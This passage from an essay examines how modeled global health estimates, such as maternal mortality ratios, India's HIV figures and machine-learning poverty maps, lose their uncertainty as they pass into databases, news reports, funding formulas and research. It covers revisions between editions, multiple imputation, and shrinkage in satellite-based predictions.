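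A more relevant test would withhold all the data from one country at a time and predict its maternal mortality from its region and covariates. Neither of the UN model's two tests was designed to do this. Even that test would assume that countries without data are like those with data, which is doubtful because war and weak government can both raise maternal mortality and stop surveys.

### Revisions as a second test

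Each new edition of the estimates provides another test of the intervals. If a producer's 95% intervals for 2020 are realistic, more than 95% of them should contain the producer's later estimates for 2020, because successive editions use mostly the same data.

GBD 2021 failed this test. It put the global ratio in 2020 at 148, with an interval of 126 to 174. The next edition, GBD 2023, puts the ratio at 191 in 2023, and the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation says it had been falling by only about 0.5% a year since 2015. That implies a ratio of about 194 for 2020, which is almost four of GBD 2021's standard errors above its estimate. If the old interval had been right, the chance of a change this large would have been less than one in a thousand.

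Down To Earth's *Five countries account for over a third of global maternal deaths* gives the new edition's estimates as 280,000 maternal deaths in 2015 and 240,000 in 2023. Unless the number dipped sharply in between, the new figure for 2020 is also above the old upper limit of 229,211.

The new edition could be the one that is wrong, but the old interval was meant to include the true value and did not include IHME's next estimate.

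Alkema and colleagues tested the UN model by comparing its estimates for 2007 made without later data with those made using all the data. In developing countries, 91% of the updated estimates fell inside the earlier 80% intervals. This suggests that the intervals allow well for new data, but the test doesn't show whether they allow for changes to the model, which was the same both times. When IHME moved to GBD 2023, it added data and changed its methods, so that revision also reflects structural uncertainty.

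Revisions change estimates for past years as well as recent ones. *Global burden of maternal disorders, 1990–2021*, which uses GBD 2021, gives a ratio of 147.8 for 2021, down 43.2% from 1990, which implies a 1990 ratio of about 260.

| IHME edition | Ratio in 1990 | Latest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 paper | 320 | 251 (2008) |
| GBD 2021 | about 260 | 148 (2021) |
| GBD 2023 | 321 | 191 (2023) |

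The last two editions give different levels of maternal mortality but similar declines, 43% in GBD 2021 and 40% in GBD 2023. Mixing the editions is as misleading as mixing the two producers was in 2010. Taking 1990 from GBD 2021 and 2023 from GBD 2023 gives a fall of 27%, and the reverse combination gives 54%. Errors in the level often affect all years in the same way, so a trend within one edition can be more reliable than any of its individual values.

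Revised estimates can also change targets. Under a WHO strategy, countries with a maternal mortality ratio below 420 in 2010 should cut it by at least two-thirds by 2030. If a new edition raises a country's 2010 figure from 300 to 360, its target rises from 100 to 120, even if care in its hospitals has not changed.

Byass and colleagues note that Ghana's health planners ranked sickle cell disorders fourth among causes of lost healthy life in 1980, while IHME's estimates ranked them 20th in 1990 and 24th in 2010. The disease is inherited, so its frequency in West Africa can't have changed much in thirty years. Some of the fall in rank might reflect changes in other diseases, but most of it probably comes from different data and methods.

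### India's HIV estimate

Sometimes a large survey shows that a modeled figure was wrong. In 2006 UNAIDS, the United Nations program on HIV and AIDS, estimated that 5.7 million people in India were living with HIV, with a range from 3.4 to 9.4 million. The estimate was modeled because nobody had tested a representative sample of the population. Statisticians extrapolated to all adults from blood tests at selected clinics, such as public antenatal clinics and clinics for sexually transmitted infections.

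India's National Family Health Survey then tested more than 100,000 adults in their homes and found that 0.28% had HIV, compared with the roughly 0.9% implied by the earlier estimate. In July 2007 the Indian government, UNAIDS and WHO published a new estimate of 2.5 million people with HIV, with a range from 2.0 to 3.1 million, which was entirely below the old range.

The old range was wide, with an upper end almost three times its lower end, but it didn't allow for the possibility that people who attend public clinics have much higher rates of HIV than other adults. Poorer people used those clinics more, and private doctors sometimes referred patients with HIV to public hospitals. More blood tests from the same clinics would have narrowed the range without correcting for this difference.

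The survey was imperfect too, because household surveys miss people who live on the street or in institutions and reach too few sex workers and people who inject drugs. Some people may also refuse a blood test because they know they have HIV. The 2007 estimate allowed for high-risk groups, which is why it corresponds to a prevalence of 0.36% rather than 0.28%. It was still a modeled estimate, but it was based on a much better survey.

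The revision also lowered the world total. In its 2006 report, UNAIDS estimated that 39.5 million people had HIV, with a range from 34.7 to 47.1 million. Its 2007 report gave 33.2 million, which is below that range. The biggest single reason for the change was India, where UNAIDS had overestimated the number of people with HIV by about three million.

### Filling a gap once

Errors also disappear from view when someone takes a modeled estimate, puts it in a data gap and carries on as if it were an observation. This is imputation, and the statistician Donald Rubin worked out how to account for the error that it adds. The method, multiple imputation, fills each gap several times with different plausible values, repeats the analysis for each version, and combines the results with this rule:

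T = U + (1 + 1/m)B

Here m is the number of times the analyst fills the gap. U is the average of the squared standard errors from the m analyses, which measures ordinary sampling error. B is the variance of the m answers, which measures how much the answer changes with the value used to fill the gap. T is the total variance, and its square root is the standard error to report. The 1/m term accounts for the analyst drawing only a finite number of values.

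Suppose a country has three provinces with the same number of births. Surveys give maternal mortality ratios of 300 and 350 in two of them, each with a standard error of 30. The third province has no survey, and a model predicts 400. The national ratio is the average of the three, 350.

If the analyst enters 400 and treats it as another survey result with a standard error of 30, the variance of the average is (900 + 900 + 900) ÷ 9 = 300. The standard error is 17, and the 95% interval is 316 to 384.

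Now suppose the model's prediction for the third province is really quite uncertain, and five plausible survey results drawn from it are 280, 340, 400, 460 and 520. The national averages are then 310, 330, 350, 370 and 390. Their variance, B, is 1,000. U is still 300, so

T = 300 + (1 + 1/5) × 1,000 = 1,500

The standard error is 39, more than twice as large as in the first analysis. The 95% interval is 274 to 426 with the usual multiplier of 1.96, and 256 to 444 with the larger multiplier that Rubin's method requires with only five fills. Both analyses give a central estimate of 350, so a reader who saw only that number could not tell that the first was overconfident.

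An analyst who fills in the missing values only once gets one answer, so they can't calculate B, the variance between answers from different fills. Nothing in the results shows that this error is missing. Anyone who downloads the central estimates for 195 countries and calculates an average or fits a regression has the same problem.

The UN group calculates the uncertainty interval for a regional total from the thousands of simulated values its model produces for each country. It adds up the countries separately within each simulation, then calculates the interval from those totals. A user who has only the published central figures can't do this.

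Rubin's rule assumes that the model supplying the values is right. All five values for the third province came from the same model, so B, the variance between them, includes the model's stated uncertainty but not structural uncertainty, the uncertainty about the model itself. Using values from different models would include some of it.

As a rough illustration, the rule can combine the three global totals for 2020, treating each as one fill. They average about 278,000 deaths. The standard error is about 20,000 from the uncertainty within the models alone, and about 88,000 after adding the variance between them. The three models aren't a random sample of all possible models, and part of the variance between them comes from GMatH's late deaths. Replacing GMatH's total with the 260,000 deaths that its ratio implies lowers the standard error to about 65,000, which is still more than three times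 the within-model figure.

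## How policymakers come to treat estimates as observed facts

Until 1998, WHO printed doubtful figures in italics and left missing ones blank in its annual tables, so anyone copying a doubtful figure into a speech or a budget saw the warning.

The later tables have few of either. According to AbouZahr and colleagues, the 2016 edition of *World Health Statistics* gave values for 34 health-related indicators, and many were modeled estimates based on little national data. WHO publishes its methods online, and for some estimates it uses colors to show how much data each country had. But readers now have to look for information that the typeface used to show.

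The UN has a similar problem in its reports on the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the targets that its member states set for 2030. Its *Statistical Annex I and II* (2025) uses one asterisk to mark a value as provisional, estimated or subject to a major revision, so the reader can't tell which applies.

### Codes for the origin of a number

The UN keeps the values behind these reports in a public database. It grew from about 330,000 records in 2016 to more than 3 million in 2025, according to the IAEG-SDGs' *Lessons from a Decade of Sustainable Development Goal Monitoring* (2026), a review for the expert group that oversees the indicators. For each indicator, an international agency known as the custodian submits the values. WHO does this for maternal mortality. The custodian can attach a code to each value to show its "nature":

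| Nature | Who produced the value, and from what |
|---|---|
| Country data | The country produced and published it |
| Country adjusted | The country produced it, and the agency changed it to make it comparable |
| Estimated | The agency produced it from national data on the same quantity |
| Modeled | The agency predicted it from covariates because there were no data on the quantity |
| Global monitoring | The agency regularly produces it for global reports, using country data |

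By these definitions, Papua New Guinea's maternal mortality ratio was a modeled value in 2014, when the country had no observations, and Nigeria's was an estimated value, although the same equation produced both.

The United Nations' *Guidelines for the Global Data Structure Definition for Sustainable Development Goals Indicators* (2021) require custodians to supply the unit of measurement, but not the nature code or the upper and lower bounds of the interval. A custodian can therefore submit a valid record that gives a ratio for a country and year without an interval or any sign of the ratio's origin.

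Custodians also use the codes inconsistently. Development Initiatives' *Is the SDG monitoring framework broken?* (2023) found four different codes or combinations of codes in one food insecurity series, across 43 countries in sub-Saharan Africa in a single year. One combination, "country adjusted plus global reporting data", leaves it unclear how much the agency had changed the data.

The share of the database that is modeled is therefore hard to determine. Development Initiatives found that only 44% of 194 indicators consisted mainly of country data in 2019. The other 56% includes adjusted and estimated values as well as modeled ones, so it is an upper limit for the modeled share. An indicator can have several data series, and counted by series, the countries' share was 33.2%.

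World Bank researchers used another definition of reported data in the World Economic Forum's *How can we measure progress on the Sustainable Development Goals?* (2021). They found that countries had reported at least one value for 55% of the indicators between 2015 and 2019, counting estimated values but not modeled ones. Under that definition, a country can get credit for reporting a number that an international agency produced.

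Development Initiatives compared health figures on the Malaysian government's SDG site with those in the UN database. Of the 17 indicators for which Malaysia had published data, the UN database reproduced only seven accurately.

| Malaysia | National figures, 2018 / 2019 / 2020 | UN database, 2018 / 2019 / 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis cases per 100,000 people | 78.6 / 80.9 / 72.6 | 92 / 92 / 92 |
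| Deaths under five per 1,000 births | 8.8 / 7.7 / 6.9 | 8.4 / 8.6 / 8.6 |
| Children given the DTP vaccine (%) | 110.2 / 98.4 / 97.7 | 99 / 98 / 98 |

Child mortality fell by 22% in the national series and rose slightly in the UN's. The national figures aren't always better, though. A vaccination rate of 110% is impossible, and a rate above 100% usually means officials divided the doses given by too low an estimate of the number of children. The UN's 99% is closer to the true rate. For tuberculosis, the national figure is probably the number of cases clinics found, while WHO adds an estimate of the cases they missed.

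Countries are supposed to check the agencies' values before publication. A national statistics office has two weeks to reply, and the agency can treat silence as consent. Development Initiatives cites a UN study of 38 mostly European countries in which most respondents said they had not received a request to check values. Some of the agencies' contact details were out of date.

Putting the label "estimate" in the name of a series seems to be the best way to keep it attached to the data. The World Bank publishes the UN group's ratios as "Maternal mortality ratio (modeled estimate, per 100,000 live births)", so anyone who downloads the file also gets the label. *Data collection and processing*, an online data manual, keeps the words "modeled ILO estimate" when it reproduces the name of another World Bank series (the ILO is the International Labour Organization). But a name applies to the whole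 series, so Australia's figure, which is close to a count, has the same label as Papua New Guinea's, which is a prediction. The label also disappears when somebody gives a chart a shorter title.

### One death every seven minutes

Nigeria's maternal mortality figure shows how the remaining labels disappear outside the database. In April 2025, the UN group published its estimate of 75,000 deaths for 2023 with an uncertainty interval.

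On the day of publication, UNICEF's *Aid cuts threaten fragile progress in ending maternal deaths, UN agencies warn* (2025) announced a 40% fall in maternal deaths worldwide since 2000, "mainly due to improved access to essential health services". A reader would assume that somebody had observed both the fall and its cause. Some newspapers were careful to present the Nigerian total as an estimate. For example, IPP Media's *Childbirth deaths alarm sub-Saharan Africa* reported "an estimated 75,000" deaths.

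At a handover of hygiene supplies in May 2026, Francis Busiku Butichi, who runs UNICEF's field office in Maiduguri in northeastern Nigeria, said that a Nigerian woman dies in childbirth every seven minutes (News Times, *UNICEF Sounds Alarm as Nigeria Faces One Maternal Death Every Seven Minutes*, 2026). This figure almost certainly comes from the UN estimate of 75,000 maternal deaths a year, because dividing the 525,600 minutes in a year by 75,000 gives 7.0.

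The conversion makes the number more vivid and removes any sign that it came from a model. Converted the same way, the UN's own interval would range from one death every four and a half minutes to one every ten, and the 2024 survey's ratio would give about one every 12 minutes. The phrase "in childbirth" also leaves out deaths during pregnancy and in the weeks after birth.

The news reports then added a claim about the trend. News Times described the situation as deteriorating, and Onuado wrote of a worsening rate in *A Woman Dies In Childbirth Every 7 Minutes In Nigeria*, but the UN's own estimates for Nigeria have been falling slowly.

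In July another outlet published a story under the headline "UNICEF Exposes Nigeria's Worsening Maternal Mortality Crisis". UNICEF (2026) responded on 9 July that it had released no new report and that the figures appeared to come from the UN group's report of April 2025. The outlet had thus reported a modeled estimate for 2023, which UNICEF had helped to produce, as news about the summer of 2026.

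One of UNICEF's own officials had apparently given the figure in its most striking form, so it would be unfair to blame only the journalists. AbouZahr and colleagues also describe a demand for such numbers. Journalists tend to think international organizations are more authoritative than governments, and they want recent, comparable figures, which usually only a prediction can provide. Technical staff in ministries told WHO that policymakers and the media want a single figure and that it is hard to explain a range to them. Abdi, Bashir and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health*, go further and say that uncertainty intervals are routinely dropped before estimates reach policymakers. They don't count how often this happens, but the Nigerian case fits their description.

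### The year of the last observation

Sometimes the date of the data gets lost. In September 2015, world leaders met in New York to review the Millennium Development Goals. The UN's final report gave 2015 values for almost every target.

Boerma, Victora and Abouzahr (2018), in *Monitoring country progress and achievements by making global predictions*, looked up the data behind those values in 81 countries that accounted for about 95% of the world's maternal deaths. In the median country, the latest maternal mortality data were for 2008 and the latest child mortality data were for 2010. Only 7% of the countries had maternal data for 2012 or later, and five had no usable data.

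If a government had sharply reduced maternal deaths after 2010, the 2015 assessment would therefore have missed it in most cases, just as it would have missed a sharp deterioration. Boerma and colleagues compare this to giving pupils final grades based on forecasts from their first year.

The predictions were then checked against surveys from 2015 and 2016, which came out after the assessment. Eight countries had new surveys of maternal mortality. The median difference between the survey result and the prediction was 35% for the UN and 55% for IHME, and three of the survey results fell outside both producers' uncertainty ranges.

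Part of that difference comes from the surveys rather than from forecasting error, because the surveys look back over several years and may undercount women's deaths. The comparison for child mortality is fairer, because surveys measure it better. In ten countries, the median difference was 15% for the UN and 19% for IHME. An error of 15% could easily change whether a country seems to have met a target.

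### How an estimate enters a funding formula

A funding formula uses one number per country, so it leaves out the uncertainty interval. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, for example, uses modeled estimates directly in its formula. For its 2020–2022 grants, the Fund reserved 50% of the money for HIV, 18% for tuberculosis and 32% for malaria. Within each disease, a country's share depended on its disease burden multiplied by a factor that was lower for richer countries. The Fund then applied upper and lower limits and adjusted for circumstances that the formula did not cover.

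For malaria, the burden was

burden = cases + deaths + 0.05 × case rate + 0.05 × death rate

after putting each term on a common scale. The Fund used averages for 2000 to 2004, so that countries wouldn't lose money for having reduced malaria since then. That is a sensible reason. But most of the countries with heavy malaria had no working death register in those years, so a large part of the formula rests on deaths that nobody recorded and nobody can now go back to count.

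Suppose a country has 3% of the world's malaria cases and 3% of the deaths, and $4 billion is available. If we ignore the two small rate terms and the income factor, the country gets 3% of the money, or $120 million. If WHO revises its model and the country's estimated share of deaths rises to 4%, its share of the money rises to 3.5%, or $140 million, even though nothing has changed in the country and no one has observed another death.

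Only the shares affect the allocation, so an error that changes every country's estimate by the same proportion does not change how much each receives. In the 2012 dispute, IHME's total for malaria deaths was almost twice WHO's, but both put 91% of the deaths in Africa, so a formula of this kind would have given Africa about the same amount with either set of estimates. Allocations change when the estimates disagree about individual countries' shares, and those disagreements tend to be larger than disagreements about continents.

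The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), a US agency that gives large grants to well-governed poor countries, uses estimates to decide which are eligible. On the scorecard it used in the early 2020s, a country had to pass at least 10 of 20 indicators, among other conditions. For most indicators, passing meant scoring above the median for countries at a similar income level. One indicator was the share of children vaccinated, as estimated by WHO and UNICEF. Another combined access to water and sanitation with child mortality figures from the UN's model.

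When a threshold determines the result, a small error either has no effect or reverses it. Suppose the median vaccination rate is 83% and a country's estimate is 84%, with a standard error of five points. The country passes, but there is about a 42% chance that its true rate is below the median. MCC's board has some discretion, and one indicator rarely decides eligibility, but a country that passes exactly 10 indicators could lose its eligibility because of a one-point revision.

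Funders can instead pay governments for the results they report, but then governments have little reason to look for mistakes in their reports. In its early years, Gavi, the vaccine alliance, paid governments $20 for each additional child they reported vaccinating. In 2008, Stephen Lim and other IHME researchers compared these reports with estimates from household surveys. Governments had reported 13.9 million additional children, but the survey-based estimate was 7.4 million. Gavi had paid $290 million, while the survey-based figure would have justified about $150 million. Some of the difference between the reports and the surveys may have been honest error.

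### Rediscovering the model's assumptions

Researchers also use the estimates as data, including some who want to know what reduces maternal mortality. This can mislead them if they study a factor that was used to produce the estimates, because the reasoning is then circular.

Four hypothetical countries have no observations of maternal mortality. They have the same fertility, skilled attendance and number of women's deaths per birth, and differ only in income. As in the earlier invented example, the model assumes an income coefficient of 0.3. The last column gives the true ratios, which nobody knows.

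| Country | Income per person | Modeled ratio | True ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,500 | 492 | 420 |
| B | $3,000 | 400 | 510 |
| C | $6,000 | 325 | 300 |
| D | $12,000 | 264 | 350 |

An analyst downloads the third column and fits a line to the logarithms of the ratio and of income. The slope is −0.30, so a country with 10% more income has a ratio about 3% lower. The fit is perfect (R² = 1), which might make a journal referee suspicious, but a real data set would include some countries with observations, and the fit would look more natural.

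With the true ratios, the slope would be about −0.16, and income would account for only 37% of the variation. The 0.3 that the analyst found is the value the statisticians assumed. Adding more countries without data would make the result look more certain, even though each one only repeats the same assumption.

The circularity can be harder to spot than this. An analyst studying how electricity supply affects maternal mortality may not know that the mortality estimates depend on income. Richer countries have more electricity, so the analyst will find that electricity is associated with lower maternal mortality whether or not it saves lives.

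How much this matters depends on how many of the values are based on observations. An analyst could avoid most of the problem by using only the countries and years with observations, but couldn't identify them from the World Bank's label, which describes the entire series as modeled.

### Deaths averted

Organizations also build new estimates from published ones. DKT International, a charity that sells low-priced contraceptives in many countries, estimates in *DKT's 2025 Contribution to Reducing Maternal Mortality Rates (MMR)* that its work prevented 55,455 maternal deaths in 2025, including 26,413 in Nigeria.

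DKT needed a figure for maternal deaths in 2025, but the UN's series ended in 2023. DKT fitted a trend line to world totals from 1990 to 2023, which gave 264,333 deaths for 2025, or 1.7% more than the UN's 260,000 for 2023. It then raised every country's total by the same percentage, whatever the country's own trend, so Nigeria's rose from 75,000 to 76,250.

The trend line also presumably joins values from different editions of the estimates, because the UN group's 2025 edition starts in 2000.

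DKT's table doesn't explain how it calculated the deaths averted. Charities of this kind usually estimate how many pregnancies their contraceptives prevented and multiply by the country's maternal mortality ratio. If DKT did the same, its figure for each country is proportional to the UN's ratio. Nigeria's 26,413 would fall to about 15,200 with the ratio from the 2024 survey, and would range from about 19,100 to 41,000 across the UN's 80% interval. That range excludes uncertainty in the number of pregnancies prevented.

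Nigeria accounts for almost half of DKT's world total, so the headline number depends heavily on the most disputed national estimate in the field. The contraceptives do save lives, because fewer pregnancies mean fewer maternal deaths. But a donor comparing charities by cost per death averted would be comparing the outputs of several models, each built on the results of another. The figures in the table have no uncertainty intervals, and the total is given to the last digit, which makes it look like a count.

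### Ministries that prefer their own figures

So far, the people who treat estimates as facts have mostly been aid officials, journalists and researchers. Health ministries in the countries concerned are often much more skeptical. Boerma and Mathers, then WHO statisticians, wrote in *The World Health Organization and global health estimates* (2015) that relatively few countries regularly used global estimates in national decisions. Three years later, Boerma and colleagues found that countries with working death registers tend to trust their registers over global estimates, even when the registers are incomplete. Countries without registers mostly rely on their latest household survey.

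Politics is part of the reason. AbouZahr and colleagues point out that a minister's career can end over maternal mortality or malaria, and that the opposition can use a high UN estimate against the government. Many governments were angry in 2000 when WHO ranked their health systems using estimates they had no part in making.

Ministries also have technical reasons to object to modeled estimates. Revisions change their targets, and some estimates have been hard to believe. IHME estimated that fewer than 200,000 children worldwide had tuberculosis in 2013, according to Boerma and Mathers, but countries had notified WHO of about 350,000 cases in children in 2012. Clinics do misdiagnose tuberculosis, so the true figure could be below the notified one, but a ministry that had just counted its patients would want a good explanation for the lower estimate.

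The local figures that ministries prefer can be just as misleading. In November 2026 the Nigerian government reported that the maternal case fatality rate in the health facilities it supports through a national fund had fallen from 80.5 in 2024 to 31.9 in September 2026, according to allAfrica's *Maternal Case Fatality Rate Drops By 60 Percent in Supported Health Facilities* (2026). These figures come from actual patients, unlike the UN's estimate, but the government was reporting on its own program. A case fatality rate also compares deaths with patients, so it falls if clinics begin to treat many more women at low risk.

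Three days later, Adelagun (2026), in *North accounts for most of Nigeria's recorded maternal deaths*, reported that health facilities had recorded thousands of maternal deaths in the first nine months of the year. The UN's estimate for 2023 implies about 56,000 in nine months. Facilities don't see women who die at home, and in the 2024 survey more than half of births had no skilled attendant, so the facility count has to be too low, but the count alone doesn't show by how much. Abdi and colleagues also cite a Nigerian study of maternal health records in which two reporting systems agreed barely more often than they would by chance (a kappa of 0.10, where 1 is perfect agreement).

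Abdi and colleagues describe ministries differently from Boerma and Mathers. They say that in many poor countries, ministry briefings and funding proposals now routinely begin with external estimates, even when the national statisticians privately doubt them. Both accounts may be right. A ministry may plan its clinics with its own data but use the UN's figures when it asks a donor for money, since the donor will judge the proposal by those figures. In that case, the statisticians who know most about an estimate's weaknesses have a reason to keep quiet about them.

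Other governments have taken up the methods. AbouZahr and colleagues name Brazil, Chile, Mexico, South Africa and Thailand as countries that now produce estimates from their own data and assumptions. Officials in some countries have also used poor international rankings to push their politicians into action.

### Do estimates weaken the incentive to measure?

If estimates fill every gap in a table, a government or donor may see less reason to pay for a survey. Boerma and Mathers accepted that this can happen, although WHO was one of the main producers of estimates. Boerma and colleagues later suggested that more frequent estimates could be counterproductive because they give a false impression of certainty.

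The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. According to Development Initiatives, the share of SDG data series filled with countries' own data fell slightly, from 34.5% in 2015 to 33.2% in 2019. This fits the argument, but it would also be expected if statistics offices were short of money and suddenly had to report more than 200 indicators. The IAEG-SDGs review describes many offices with stagnant or shrinking budgets. A better test would compare similar indicators with and without published estimates to see where countries collected more data afterward.

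If a ministry is skeptical of the UN's estimates and ignores them, they can hardly be the reason it doesn't collect data. The argument that estimates discourage data collection is stronger for donors, who rely on the estimates and also pay for many of the surveys. Even among donors, the record is mixed. The Gates Foundation, IHME's main funder, was also the largest private donor to step in when the US canceled its contract for the Demographic and Health Surveys.

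Defenders of estimates are partly right that producing them exposes gaps in the data. Boerma and Mathers say that disagreements between producers have made people more aware of how little data there is. The UN group learned that 105 countries had no usable maternal data for 2020 to 2022 when it looked for data to put in its model. But it reports this in a methods chapter, while its tables show a number for all 195 countries. Readers would be less likely to overlook the gaps if the tables left those countries blank.

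A stronger argument for estimates is that they protect against political interference. *Metric partnerships* (Tichenor and Sridhar, 2020) describes how the founders of the Global Burden of Disease study wanted to separate the measurement of disease from advocacy. Before the study, WHO's disease programs each made their own estimates, which tended to be too high. Gavi's experience shows that governments' figures can also be wrong in the direction that brings them more money.

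But an organization can be independent of governments without being neutral. Abdi and colleagues object that the Gates Foundation pays for IHME's estimates and also uses such estimates to direct and evaluate its grants. They don't show that this has biased any particular figure. The best safeguard is probably a source that neither side controls, such as a survey whose raw data anyone can reanalyze. Even WHO and IHME agreed in a 2018 memorandum, quoted by Tichenor and Sridhar, that estimates "are no replacement for data from strong surveillance systems".

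HIV is the best example of estimates and measurement developing together. Since 2001 UNAIDS has trained national teams to produce their own estimates with simple software, instead of sending them finished numbers. At regional workshops the teams enter their own clinic and survey data and see how each input changes the result. Governments accept the estimates as their own, and AbouZahr and colleagues credit the process with improving both the data and their use. Seeing an estimate change when they add a survey gives teams a concrete reason to want another survey.

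This didn't prevent mistakes, as India's revision in 2007 showed, and it took many years and many millions of dollars. Donors at the time put HIV ahead of almost everything else. AbouZahr and colleagues report that similar work on child and maternal mortality has had far less money, too little to reach enough countries regularly.

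## Machine-learning predictions that fill gaps in surveys

The UN group fills a country's gap in maternal data with one equation and three covariates. Machine-learning models fill gaps for much smaller areas, such as a district or a few square kilometers, and can use far more inputs, including satellite images and phone records. In both cases, statisticians fit a model to existing survey data and use it to estimate the missing values.

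### Training, validation and mapping

Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Point Predictions*, built a typical model of this kind. It predicts the wealth of African neighborhoods and learns from DHS interviews, which also supply much of Africa's maternal data. The interviewers record whether a household owns items such as a television, a car or a flush toilet. The researchers used these answers to score each household from 0 (owns none of the items) to 100 (owns all of them), then averaged the scores within each of about 70,000 neighborhoods in 38 countries.

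For each neighborhood, the researchers also collected a series of daytime and nighttime satellite images covering a square about 6.7 kilometers across. Training adjusts the model's parameters until its predictions from the images are close to the surveyed scores.

To validate the model on neighborhoods it hadn't seen, Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues divided the neighborhoods into five groups, trained it on three, used the fourth to set the width of the uncertainty intervals and tested it on the fifth, then rotated the groups. The R² was 0.75. Eight recent papers on the same task report values from 0.56 to 0.76.

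To make the map, the researchers ran the model for every populated place on the continent for 2021, including places no DHS interviewer had visited.

Despite an R² of 0.75, the median 90% interval was 28.7 points wide. Around the average score, an interval of that width runs from 18.1 to 46.8, or from households with basic floors and few possessions to households with televisions and refrigerators.

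Other models use phone records. *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (Algama, Chandana and colleagues, 2026) maps poverty in Sri Lanka using satellite data and records from two phone operators, including how often people called, how far they traveled and what kind of handset they had. When tested against the 2012 census in 13,985 small divisions, the map identified 83% of the poorest quarter, compared with 45% for a map based on night lights alone and 25% expected from random choice.

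The census has no question on income, so "poorest" here means lowest on an index of housing and possessions. The researchers compared that index with World Bank consumption estimates for larger divisions, and it identified only 17 of the 25 with the lowest estimated consumption. A model that predicted the index perfectly would still miss the other eight. The World Bank's figures are also modeled, so it isn't clear which list is more accurate.

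### Why the worst-off places look better than they are

Satellite images reveal only part of what makes one place poorer than another. For the rest, the guess that keeps squared errors smallest is the average, so the predictions bunch together. For a least-squares model, which minimizes those errors,

spread of predictions = √R² × spread of true values

where the spread is the standard deviation. With an R² of 0.7, the predictions have √0.7 = 84% of the true spread. This is shrinkage, as in the UN's maternal model. A typical place's distance from the average shrinks even more, to 70%, because random errors put some of the lost spread back.

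Suppose the share of births with a skilled attendant is normally distributed across a country's 1,000 districts, with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 15 points. The 100 districts with the lowest shares have a true average of about 34%, but on a map with an R² of 0.7 they average about 42%.

Suppose the health ministry wants to send midwives to the worst-off tenth of districts. The true cutoff is about 41%, so the average district in that group looks slightly too well off to qualify. The table shows the results of two rules.

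| Rule | Districts selected | Truly in the worst tenth | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted attendance below 41% | 63 | 45 | 55 |
| The 100 lowest predictions | 100 | 60 | 40 |

Choosing the districts with the lowest predictions works better because shrinkage alone doesn't change their order. But random errors reorder the districts, and 40 of the 100 places still go to the wrong ones.

In the African data, Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues set a poverty line at a score of 20. The model's central predictions misclassified 20% of the neighborhoods below the line as above it, and 13% of those above the line as below it.

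In the example, districts with a prediction of 42% do have 42% attendance on average, so the map gives the best guess for any single district, and shrinkage isn't a mistake in the model. But in the districts where attendance is truly lowest, the map's predictions are too high on average.

### What shrinkage does to a program's measured effect

Researchers also use these maps to judge aid programs, since a map covers places and years that surveys missed. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025), in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, describe the shrinkage with a straight line:

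prediction = k × true value + m + random error

They prove that if a program goes to randomly chosen places, the effect measured from the map is k times the true effect. In the example, k is 0.7 and m is 18. If a program raises attendance from 60% to 70%, the predictions rise from 60% to 67%, so the measured gain is 7 points instead of 10. A ministry might then prefer a worse program whose 8-point gain was measured in a survey.

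Their simplest correction subtracts m from each prediction and divides by k, which turns 60 and 67 back into 60 and 70. It needs no new survey, because k and m come from survey data that the model's builders held back. But the correction enlarges the random errors. The corrected predictions would have a standard deviation of about 18 points, more than the true 15, and would put about 142 districts below the ministry's cutoff instead of 100. The corrected map is therefore better for comparing groups of districts, while the original is better for estimating the value of a single district.

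The proof also assumes that the model's errors are unrelated to the program, which is doubtful for many health programs. Training midwives changes nothing that a satellite can record, so the map might show no effect. A program that paved roads and installed street lamps might seem to raise attendance even if no more women gave birth with a midwife present. Dividing by k can't fix either problem. This is the same kind of circularity as in the UN's estimates, which assume that attendance lowers the maternal mortality ratio.

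### High scores and places without surveys

Validation scores can be too high when the test places are next to the training places. Neighboring villages tend to be similarly poor, so a model can score well by giving each village about the same estimate as its neighbors. When Algama and colleagues split the Sri Lankan divisions at random, their map identified 4.1 percentage points more of the poorest quarter than when they kept neighboring divisions in the same group. They also couldn't rule out that part of their image-processing model had been trained on the test divisions, so even the lower score may be too high.

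Errors were 10.8% larger in divisions whose wealth differed from that of their neighbors. One example is a poor settlement in a prosperous district, which is the kind of place a poverty map ought to show.

As with the UN's maternal model, even a test that keeps neighbors together can't include places that have no data. Many of these places are in conflict zones or remote areas, where the relationship between images and health may differ from the one the model learned. Satellite images still show a town's roofs and roads after fighting has closed its clinics, so a model trained in peaceful districts would probably overestimate skilled birth attendance there.

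Dutt, Gader and Singh (2026), in *Joint Utilization of Geospatial and census proxies for Autoencoder-Assisted Downscaling (JUGAAD)*, used India's national surveys of topics such as spending, work, farming, housing and debt. The surveys give figures for districts, and the researchers wanted to map 475 indicators for clusters of about 20 villages. They first had to fill gaps in the district data. Housing had the most gaps, with values missing for up to 104 districts (16%).

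For each indicator, they trained a small neural network to predict it from other survey topics, so one network might predict a district's housing from its spending and debts. They cross-validated the networks by hiding parts of the known data and predicting them from the rest. The mean R² for each topic was between 0.945 and 0.990.

These scores are good evidence that the survey topics are closely related in districts that have data on all of them. If a district is missing only its debt figures by accident, the network will probably fill them in well. But every hidden housing value in the test came from a district where interviewers had collected housing data. Dutt and colleagues suggest that the gaps exist because data are hard to collect in some districts. If those districts are also unusual in other ways, the scores are weak evidence of how well the network fills their gaps.

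The score also covers only the first step. To map the village clusters, the researchers trained another model on each district's census figures, geography and state, then applied it to the clusters. When they checked the predictions by averaging them within each district, the weighted R² ranged from 0.29 for farming in 2011 to 0.69 for spending in 2001. Even these scores may be too high, because the model seems to have trained on the same districts. Some of the figures it trained on were also filled-in values.

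Nobody checked the predictions for individual clusters. Suppose a district has five equally large clusters in which 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% of births have a skilled attendant. A map that showed 40% for all five would match the district average exactly. So would a map that reversed the order, but planners relying on it would send midwives to the cluster with the highest coverage.

*Global high-resolution estimates of the UN Human Development Index* trained its model on provinces, then compared the model's predictions for much smaller places with surveyed wealth in DHS neighborhoods. The squared correlation was 0.71. This is evidence that the predictions track wealth in small places, but squared correlation ignores differences in level and spread, so a map whose predictions are severely shrunk toward the average can score as well as one with no shrinkage.

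### Maps against counts on the ground

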